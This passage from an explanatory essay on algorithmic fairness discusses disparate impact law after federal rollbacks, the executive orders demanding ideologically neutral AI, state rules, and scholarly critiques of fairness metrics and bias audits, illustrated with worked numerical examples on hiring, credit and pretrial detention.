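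In the housing case, the Supreme Court relied on the statute's wording about effects and on 1988 amendments that made sense only if disparate impact claims already existed. The credit act has supporting history but no such wording, which gives the Bureau the stronger textual case. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the credit act allows disparate impact claims, and since 2024 judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute.

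Even if a court rejects the Bureau's reading, the ruling may do little for people who borrowed in the meantime. The act protects lenders that follow an official rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes it down. A future Bureau could restore the old test, but only for later conduct.

### What survives

| Law | What it covers | Federal enforcement | Private disparate impact claims |
|---|---|---|---|
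| Title VII | Employment | Withdrawn | Yes, under the 1991 statute |
| Fair Housing Act | Housing and home loans | Withdrawn; the housing department proposed in January 2026 to delete its regulation | Yes, under the 2015 decision |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | All credit | Ended by the 2026 rule | In dispute, with a defense for lenders that follow the rule |
| Title VI | Recipients of federal money | Removed from the Justice Department's regulations | No, since 2001 |
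| New Jersey Law Against Discrimination | Employment, housing, credit and more | None; the state enforces it | Yes |

A lender that uses one scoring model for both mortgages and car loans can now have different duties for each. The Fair Housing Act still allows claims about the mortgages, but the lender can cite the new Regulation B in defense of the car loans.

State law fills part of the gap. In December 2025 New Jersey adopted detailed rules on disparate impact that cover automated hiring tools. Its civil rights agency had already advised in January 2025 that an employer or landlord can be liable for a discriminatory tool that another company built. In July 2025 Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest. The state alleged that Earnest's underwriting model disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants by considering the average default rate at each applicant's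 college, and that Earnest had failed to test the model for disparate impact. National lenders therefore still have reason to test their models, but because of state law rather than federal examinations.

The administration could challenge these state laws, as it challenged Colorado's. It would have trouble arguing that Title VII overrides them, because Title VII preserves state discrimination laws unless they require or permit something that Title VII prohibits. That limit would not apply to an equal protection challenge.

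### The demand for neutral models

The administration withdrew one expectation of fairness but created another. Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", signed on July 23, 2025, sets two conditions for the language models that federal agencies buy. Models must be truthful, which includes acknowledging uncertainty. They must also be ideologically neutral, so a developer may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as the main threat to both conditions. Its examples include an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and America's founders.

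The Office of Management and Budget turned this into purchasing rules in a memo of December 11, 2025, known as M-26-04. It gave agencies until March 11, 2026, to update their procedures. New contracts for language models have to include the two conditions, and agencies are to add them to existing contracts where practicable. At a minimum, an agency asks the vendor for:

- its acceptable use policy;
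- a model, system or data card;
- guidance for users;
- a way for users to report answers that break the conditions.

An agency can also ask a vendor how it trained its model and tested it for bias. A vendor that breaks the terms and does not correct the problem can lose the contract and, under the order, be charged for removing its model.

This approach largely avoids the free speech problem that xAI raised against Colorado. If training a model is protected expression, the federal government has no more power than a state to order every developer to be neutral. But as a customer it can choose what it buys, and the order advises restraint in regulating the private market. The order may still affect private customers, because a developer that maintains one model for everyone may adjust that model to meet federal requirements. xAI also has a commercial interest in this approach, since it sells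 Grok to federal agencies and advertises it as free of the political bias it attributes to competitors.

Executive Order 14365, signed on December 11, 2025, singled out Colorado's AI act, suggesting that it might force models to give false answers to avoid different results for protected groups. The order created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws, told the Commerce Department to list burdensome state laws by March 11, 2026, and called for a federal law to override them. It also told the Federal Trade Commission to explain when state laws that require changes to truthful outputs would force developers to deceive people, which federal law forbids.

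The order does not itself override any state law, since that takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling. It had modest results in the first half of 2026. The Commerce Department had not published its list by late April, and Congress had not passed any of the proposed national frameworks when xAI sued. The intervention in Colorado was the administration's first lawsuit against a state's AI rules. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that a new federal proposal against state AI laws in July still cited Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, two months after the state had replaced it. Weiser has said he will sue if the administration withholds federal money from Colorado over its AI law.

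### Two meanings of bias

Colorado's 2024 law and the federal orders both asked developers to keep bias out of their models and relied on documents such as model cards to check whether they had, but they differ on what counts as bias.

| What happens | Under disparate impact law | Under the administration's orders |
|---|---|---|
| A model rates the same résumé lower when the name suggests another race | Discrimination | Discrimination |
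| A model applies one rule to everyone and selects 40% of one group and 24% of another | Unlawful unless the firm can justify it | Acceptable, if the firm did not intend the gap |
| The developer retrains the model to narrow that gap | A remedy | Possibly manipulation of the results by race |
| A model draws America's founders with the wrong race | Outside the law, because nobody is denied a job or loan | Bias |

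The first row matters most in practice, because a developer can run the paired-prompt test and correct what it finds without choosing between the two definitions. Most of the disagreement concerns the middle rows, where the two sides differ over whether the bias is the gap or the correction.

Ideological bias is also harder to measure than a gap in selection rates, which anyone with the records can recalculate, even if people disagree about its cause. xAI cites a blogger who asked four chatbots whether to walk or drive to a gas station 100 feet away to get gas for a car. Three answered "walk", and xAI infers that their developers gave them an environmental bias. A simpler explanation is that the three models failed to account for the need to bring the car.

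The administration's appeal to truth does not settle the middle rows either. Developers judge the accuracy of a default prediction by comparing it with the recorded outcome, which may be wrong. In the earlier example of 100 applicants whose records might be faulty, the equal opportunity constraint made the model more accurate if the records were wrong and less accurate if they were right. Whether a duty to reduce the disparity makes the model less truthful therefore depends on whether the records are right. Colorado's 2024 law required developers to document how they had examined their data sources for bias, and federal agencies can ask their vendors similar questions. Either could prompt a developer to check the disputed records.

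## Whether developer duties aim at the right target

xAI and the Justice Department want developers to have fewer duties. Other critics share the aim of reducing injustice but doubt that testing models for gaps between groups does much for the people affected. Some of them object to the fairness metrics. A legislature could agree with them and still hold developers responsible, but it would demand better evidence. Others object that the duties leave developers to make choices that belong to the public.

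### Fair models in unfair systems

Narayanan co-wrote the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, which he calls an "exercise in disillusionment". In his 2026 chapter he argues that the movement for algorithmic fairness has prevented little of the harm from automated decisions, partly because it studies the wrong thing. A voting machine can count accurately, but freedom is a property of the whole election. In the same way, he thinks, a model has statistical properties, but fairness belongs to the whole process that produces a decision, including the officials who use the model, so calling the model itself fair is a category error.

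He cites a study of Kentucky, where white defendants benefited more than Black ones after judges began to use risk scores. The gap arose because judges in mostly white rural counties became more lenient than judges in racially mixed cities, not because of the scores themselves. Within any one county, the two groups gained about equally.

Suppose groups a and b each have 1,000 defendants, and a tool recommends release for 70% of each group in every county. City judges follow half of these recommendations, rural judges follow 90%, and both detain everyone else. If 800 members of group a and 200 of group b live in the city, and the rest live in rural areas, the courts release 280 + 126 = 406 people from group a and 70 + 504 = 574 from group b. The tool satisfies demographic parity, but the courts' release rates differ by about 17 points.

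The example is a reason to move the test to the judges' decisions, where the same statistic would show the gap. The courts would then have to explain the gap, because the tool's developer does not control the judges.

Another of Narayanan's arguments is harder to answer with a better test. He imagines that ProPublica had found no racial gap in COMPAS. Courts that relied on it would still detain people for crimes they had not committed, using a score that defendants could hardly understand or challenge. People have long disputed whether that is just, and comparing groups cannot settle the question. The best reply is that discrimination law deals with one kind of wrong, and a duty to prevent discrimination does not stop a legislature from banning pretrial risk scores altogether. Narayanan worries that the campaign against disparities has drawn attention away from such questions.

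### What abstraction leaves out

Selbst, boyd and colleagues made a similar criticism several years earlier in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), and also spoke of a category error. They describe five "traps" that designers can fall into when they simplify a social problem until they can program it.

| Trap | What designers overlook | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | The people who act on the model's output | Judges follow a risk score in some cases and ignore it in others |
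| Portability | Differences between settings | A developer reuses a fairness method from hiring in a criminal court |
| Formalism | Parts of fairness that no formula captures | Firing a worker because of race is illegal, but firing the same worker for another reason may be legal |
| Ripple effect | Changes that the tool causes around it | Judges who see scores for dangerousness may give less weight to rehabilitation |
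| Solutionism | The option of not building the tool | A court predicts who will miss a hearing, when help with transport might work better |

Selbst and colleagues advise designers to include at least one human or institutional element in whatever they test, such as the judges' responses, but admit that nobody can include everything. Some abstraction is unavoidable because specialists in different disciplines cannot share information without it, although it removes nuance (de Troya et al., 2025). A regulator who receives documents from hundreds of firms also needs a few comparable figures.

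The law already avoids part of the formalism trap. Selbst and colleagues note that the four-fifths rule is only the first step in a disparate impact case. Programmers who reduce the doctrine to a ratio of 80% misread it.

### Passing an audit without working

Vendors of hiring software routinely advertise that their products have passed bias audits. As far as Narayanan knows, none has let outsiders test whether its product predicts job performance. Some of these products score video interviews, and others measure how long an applicant waits before popping a virtual balloon. When journalists digitally added a bookshelf or a pair of glasses to a candidate's video, the analysis tool Retorio scored the video much higher.

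A program that picks applicants at random can pass a bias audit. The employer in the earlier example has 1,000 applicants from each group, of whom 400 in group a and 300 in group b are qualified. The table compares picking 30% of each group at random with using the fairer of that employer's two models.

| | Random selection | The employer's fairer model |
|---|---|---|
| Selected from group a | 300 | 390 |
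| Selected from group b | 300 | 300 |
| Ratio of selection rates | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Qualified people selected | 210 of 700 | 511 of 700 |
| Unqualified people selected | 390 of 1,300 | 179 of 1,300 |

The lottery satisfies demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds. An audit under New York's rules would report a perfect ratio for it, while the useful model would look worse.

Disparate impact law does not fully close this gap. An employer must prove that a test is job-related only after somebody shows a disparity, and the lottery produces none. Employers have a reason to avoid useless software, since they pay for bad hires. But Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor suspect that many do not care, because ordinary interviews also predict performance poorly, and the software saves money and offers a legal defense.

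Narayanan also describes harms that a useless tool causes even when it treats every group alike. Applicants have to perform for a machine and guess what will earn a good score. Employers mostly use such tools to fill poorly paid jobs in shops and call centers, and rarely to hire the engineers who build them. No fairness metric detects that pattern, because each metric covers a single system.

These are objections to audits that cover only bias, and a legislature could answer them by also requiring vendors to publish, with the ratio of selection rates, evidence that a tool predicts job performance. The EU AI Act comes closer to this than New York's law, because it also requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy. But a vendor might measure accuracy against supervisors' ratings, which can themselves be biased.

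### Audits as advertising

In Narayanan's account, companies found talk of fairness less threatening than calls for deeper reform, so they adopted it. They turned the criticism into vague principles they could satisfy with technical adjustments and self-regulation, a practice critics call ethics washing.

Flexible metrics make this easier. Regoli, Castelnovo and colleagues, in *Fair Enough?*, warn of "fairwashing", in which a firm picks a simple test that makes its system look ethical. Most of the team works at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, so they describe the problem from a developer's side. They call the bare demand for fair algorithms nearly meaningless until society makes several further choices, such as:

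- which groups deserve protection in a given kind of decision;
- whether firms should collect sensitive data, such as religion, only to test for discrimination;
- where to draw the lines between age groups;
- which combinations of attributes to test.

Measuring selection rates by sex and race separately can hide a large gap. Suppose 100 people from each of four groups apply for a job, and the employer selects 20 Black women, 40 white women, 40 Black men and 20 white men. Men and women have equal selection rates of 30%, and so do Black and white applicants. But the employer selects Black women at half the rate of white women. New York's audits cover combinations of sex and race, but a firm that designs its own report can leave them out.

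An audit can also lend credibility to an unjust institution. A school system might show that its program for predicting which pupils will fail errs equally often for rich and poor pupils, and never ask why poor pupils attend worse schools. Narayanan calls fairness work on some of these tools a bandage for a bandage, because the tool already distracts from the real problem. He admits that it is hard to test whether small improvements delay larger reforms.

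Attention to bias has nonetheless led to some changes. Amsterdam's tests for bias were one reason the city abandoned its welfare model. Narayanan himself lists cases in which pressure over discrimination worked: Facebook changed how it delivers ads, Amazon scrapped a résumé screener that was biased against women, and British police revised a tool that flagged too many people from poor neighborhoods. He considers the movement's persistent push for accountability a notable achievement, since none of these changes would have happened without public scrutiny and, where necessary, legal action.

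Ethics washing is therefore a reason for stricter duties. A firm can choose a flattering metric because nobody with authority questions the choice. Empty reports are riskier for banks, whose examiners question such choices.

### When a fairness measure becomes a target

Goodhart's law holds that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022), in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?*, argue that it applies especially to fairness. A gap between groups may be a sign of injustice, but a model trained to close the gap will do so in whatever way reduces its accuracy least, whether or not that removes the injustice.

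One of their examples concerns a disease that a clinic can prevent with a treatment that has severe side effects. Suppose 150 of every 1,000 people in each group will get the disease. The model raises no false alarms, but it finds 140 of the 150 in group b and only 90 in group a, whose members more often lack symptoms. The gap correctly shows that the model is missing patients in group a.

If the developer now enforces demographic parity, the clinic has to treat 50 more people from group a, but nothing in the data distinguishes the 60 missed patients from the 850 healthy people around them. Picking 50 at random reaches about three of the patients and exposes about 47 healthy people to the side effects. The treatment rates are now equal, so comparing them no longer reveals the problem, although about 57 patients still go untreated.

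The same constraint can be right in other cases. If biased managers lower every appraisal score in group a by five points, a cut-off five points lower for that group restores equal treatment. Weerts and colleagues conclude that a constraint makes sense only if the developer knows how the inequality arose, which the developer cannot learn from the data alone.

Narayanan and his textbook's co-authors go further and argue that metrics are at best diagnostics and should never serve as constraints. "Never" is too strong, since training with an equal opportunity constraint recovers the correct rule when labels are wrong at random in the way Blum and Stangl assume. But there is a good case for using metrics as diagnostics. *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) describes two algorithms that seem morally different even though both have error rates that differ by race, so a gap in error rates alone cannot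 settle whether an algorithm is unfair.

Metrics still have a use that case-by-case judgment lacks, because they offer clear benchmarks that do not depend on context (Penn and Patty 2026, *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*). Equal error rates, for example, express the idea that people who behave alike should face similar chances of a good or bad decision. Regulators also need a number, such as the four-fifths rule, to decide when to investigate. But Meta's settlement turned a number into a target, and the company met it by counting impressions instead of people.

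### When parity harms the people it should protect

In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) make nearly the opposite criticism of fairness metrics. They think the metrics often demand too much correction, and that it is usually better to treat people with the same risk the same way.

Their rule for detaining defendants before trial starts from costs and benefits. A court should detain someone when

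risk of a violent crime ≥ cost of detaining a person / value of preventing a crime

If preventing a crime does twice as much good as a detention does harm, the risk threshold for detention is 50% for everybody. Suppose each of two groups has 1,200 defendants, and each defendant's true risk is either 60% or 20%.

| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants with a 60% risk, all detained | 600 | 240 |
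| Defendants with a 20% risk, all released | 600 | 960 |
| Defendants who would not commit a violent crime | 720 | 864 |
| Of these, detained (false positive rate) | 240 (33%) | 96 (11%) |

The false positive rate is three times as high in group a, although the court applied the same standard to everyone and estimated every risk correctly. The rates differ because more members of group a are above the threshold.

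To bring group a's rate down to 11%, the court could detain only 200 of its 600 high-risk defendants. Of the 400 it releases, 160 would have done no harm and benefit from their release, while the others commit 240 violent crimes. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that most victims of violent crime know their attacker, so most of these victims will belong to group a's communities. If a detention counts as one unit of harm and a violent crime as two, group a gains 400 and loses 480. The court could instead equalize the rates at 33% by detaining 240 low-risk members of group b, but that would prevent only 48 crimes.

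Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that the other popular tests also have faults. Leaving sex out of a risk score can harm women. In the Broward County data, women with a COMPAS score of seven reoffended about as often as men with a score of five, so a single cut-off would detain some women who posed less risk than men it released. Calibration can hide deliberate discrimination. If a bank scored applicants by neighborhood alone and ignored their incomes, its scores would be calibrated as long as groups repaid equally often within each neighborhood. But the bank would refuse creditworthy people in poor areas.

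The calculation against parity assumes, among other things, that the risk estimates are accurate. If the police record more of group a's offenses and the real risk of its high-risk defendants is 45%, releasing 400 of them leads to 180 crimes, and the group gains 400 and loses 360. Corbett-Davies and Goel would rather correct the estimates, but they concede that biased arrest data have no easy remedy. They suggest predicting violent crime, for which arrests may be less biased.

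The other assumption is that a detention does the same harm in each group. If detaining someone from group a does more than 1.2 times as much harm as detaining someone else, perhaps because many families in that group have already lost an earner to prison, parity leaves the group better off. According to the paper, unequal harm could justify different thresholds.

Corbett-Davies and Goel make a strong argument against requiring equal error rates, but none of the main duties on developers requires them. As Corbett-Davies and Goel point out, disparate impact law forbids only unjustified disparities, so a court could accept an accurate model with one sensible threshold. Their alternative also demands a lot of developers, who would have to choose the right outcome to predict, gather representative data and look for errors in the records.

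### Missing appeals

Narayanan thinks many injustices blamed on biased algorithms have a different cause. Governments have used automated systems to accuse people of welfare fraud, often based on bad data, and left them no effective way to contest the accusation. His example is the Dutch child-benefit scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters in the 2010s and ordered many to repay large sums. The prime minister and his cabinet resigned over it in January 2021.

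The scandal was also a case of discrimination. The authority's system treated a lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of risk, and the country's data protection regulator later fined the authority for it. A test for disparities could have exposed that practice, but it would not have helped Dutch parents whom the system wrongly accused. A formal right of appeal was not enough either, because the highest administrative court accepted the harsh repayment rule until 2019.

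Narayanan observes that campaigners have found it much harder to win explanations and appeals than to get firms to fix statistical gaps. Appeals require staff, and firms buy automated systems partly to save on staff. He and Kapoor also describe a pattern in which vendors promise full automation and, when errors appear, point to small print requiring a person to make the final decision.

Colorado has since moved in the direction Narayanan favors. Its 2026 law keeps individual rights such as human review but drops the duty to prevent discrimination. Neither protection can replace the other, because reviewing one person's file cannot reveal a gap between groups.

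### Who should decide?

In 2016, Amazon used data on cost and efficiency to choose which neighborhoods would get free same-day delivery. Narayanan cites an investigation that found the service covered white residents at more than twice the rate of Black residents. Regoli and colleagues add that in Boston, Amazon left out Roxbury, where 59% of residents are Black, while serving every area around it. Amazon said demographics played no part in its choices.

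A metric can measure this gap, but it can't determine how much of it Amazon should close, or how much one company should pay to undo centuries of injustice. Narayanan thinks scholars can construct a definition of fairness to support almost any answer, and that the question therefore belongs to democratic politics. He criticizes researchers for presenting it as technical, and for neglecting the slower work of changing public opinion in a country where redistribution is unpopular. Weerts and colleagues similarly ask whether machine learning practitioners have the moral authority to decide who should bear which burdens.

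Wong, in *Democratizing Algorithmic Fairness*, proposes a procedure. He starts from the theorems that make popular fairness tests incompatible. If a developer must fail some test, the choice favors one group of people over another, and those who live with the result should have a say. He adapts a framework that Norman Daniels and James Sabin designed for health systems that cannot afford every treatment. A decision about fairness is legitimate under four conditions:

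1. **Publicity:** the decision maker publishes the chosen measure and the reasons for it, and explains in plain language who gains and who loses.
2. **Relevance:** the reasons are ones that people who seek terms they can all justify to each other would accept. In the version Wong prefers, the decision maker looks for the option that is most acceptable to the people who like it least.
3. **Revision and appeals:** people can challenge the decision, and new evidence can change it.
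4. **Regulation:** a public body makes sure that the other three conditions hold.

In the detention example, a county would publish the false positive rates of 33% and 11%, the crimes that each alternative would allow, and its reasons for choosing. Defendants' families and victims of crime would both take part. By this standard Northpointe did too little. It met part of the publicity condition by defending its measure after ProPublica's report, but no public body could hold it to the other conditions.

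Wong distinguishes this from a vote. An earlier project asked online workers which features a model should use and built their combined answers into it. He objects that adding up preferences doesn't require people to give reasons or respond to anyone else's reasons.

He admits that the framework is incomplete. It assumes that the competing claims are all justifiable, and it needs an account of who takes part, including whether non-citizens do. It may also favor people who are used to arguing in public. In practice, a county could hold hearings about its one risk tool, but thousands of employers could not hold them for every résumé screener, so a legislature would have to settle the main questions for employers in advance.

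Legislatures have already settled some questions about fairness. Congress prohibited unjustified disparate impact in employment in 1991, so a developer that looks for a less discriminatory model is carrying out a democratic decision. Legislatures can also remove protection, as Colorado's did under pressure from business. Anti-discrimination law exists partly because majorities neglect minorities, so public opinion is a poor test of how much protection a minority should get. Wong's preferred relevance condition handles this problem better than Narayanan's appeal to public opinion because it gives most weight to the people a decision hurts most.

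This objection does not excuse developers. Even if the public decides how much disparity to tolerate, somebody has to measure the disparity, disclose it and explain the choices that the public left open, and much of that work can be done only by the developer.

### Designing the whole decision process

Narayanan wants researchers to stop studying algorithms in isolation and ask how to design "algorithmic bureaucracies," his term for organizations that make decisions partly by software. He would examine three levels: the organization's goals, the policies meant to achieve them, and the officials or programs that decide individual cases.

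Officials seldom state their goals precisely; they compare a few concrete policies and pick one. A machine learning model, however, needs an explicit goal from the start, and engineers may choose whichever goal is convenient. In organ transplants, one author writes, algorithms have favored getting the most benefit from each organ over other values, such as how deserving a patient is, with little public debate.

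For policy, he recommends measuring costs that researchers usually ignore. Suppose an agency has $100,000 to help poor families at $100 each. If it spends $40,000 on an accurate model, it can help 600 families, and if 90% of them are in need, it reaches 540 needy families. If it uses a crude rule that costs nothing, it can help 1,000 families, and even if only 60% are in need, it reaches 600. A debate about the model's fairness would overlook the crude rule, which reaches more families in need.

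Thresholds deserve the same scrutiny. Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of a crime and spending time in jail. The answers implied that even a short detention does grave harm, and Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing tool can identify people dangerous enough to justify it. In the detention example, if preventing a crime does only 1.5 times as much good as a detention does harm, the threshold rises from 50% to 67%. The court then releases everyone, so both groups have a false positive rate of zero.

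The officials who decide individual cases also matter. In one study, about 10% of judges did better than the algorithm when they overrode it, apparently because they had information that it lacked. Narayanan would design tools to help other judges learn from these judges, and he thinks predictive tools should for now support human decisions, not replace them.

His approach is harder to carry out than a bias audit. Researchers need access to an organization and may need years to measure the results, while a developer has to decide about a product this month. As he acknowledges, cost–benefit analysis has historically served opponents of regulation, because costs are easier to count than benefits. His conclusion that the fairness movement has had little effect rests on a survey of prominent cases, which would miss discrimination that firms quietly found and fixed.

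Studying the whole process would also help to assign duties. In the health care study, the developer chose to predict costs, the hospital chose the cut-off and ran doctors' reviews that corrected little, and the wider health system had given Black patients less care. Replacing cost as the prediction target would not have fixed the hospital's or the health system's part of the problem, but it was the developer's job, and the developer already had the data to do it.
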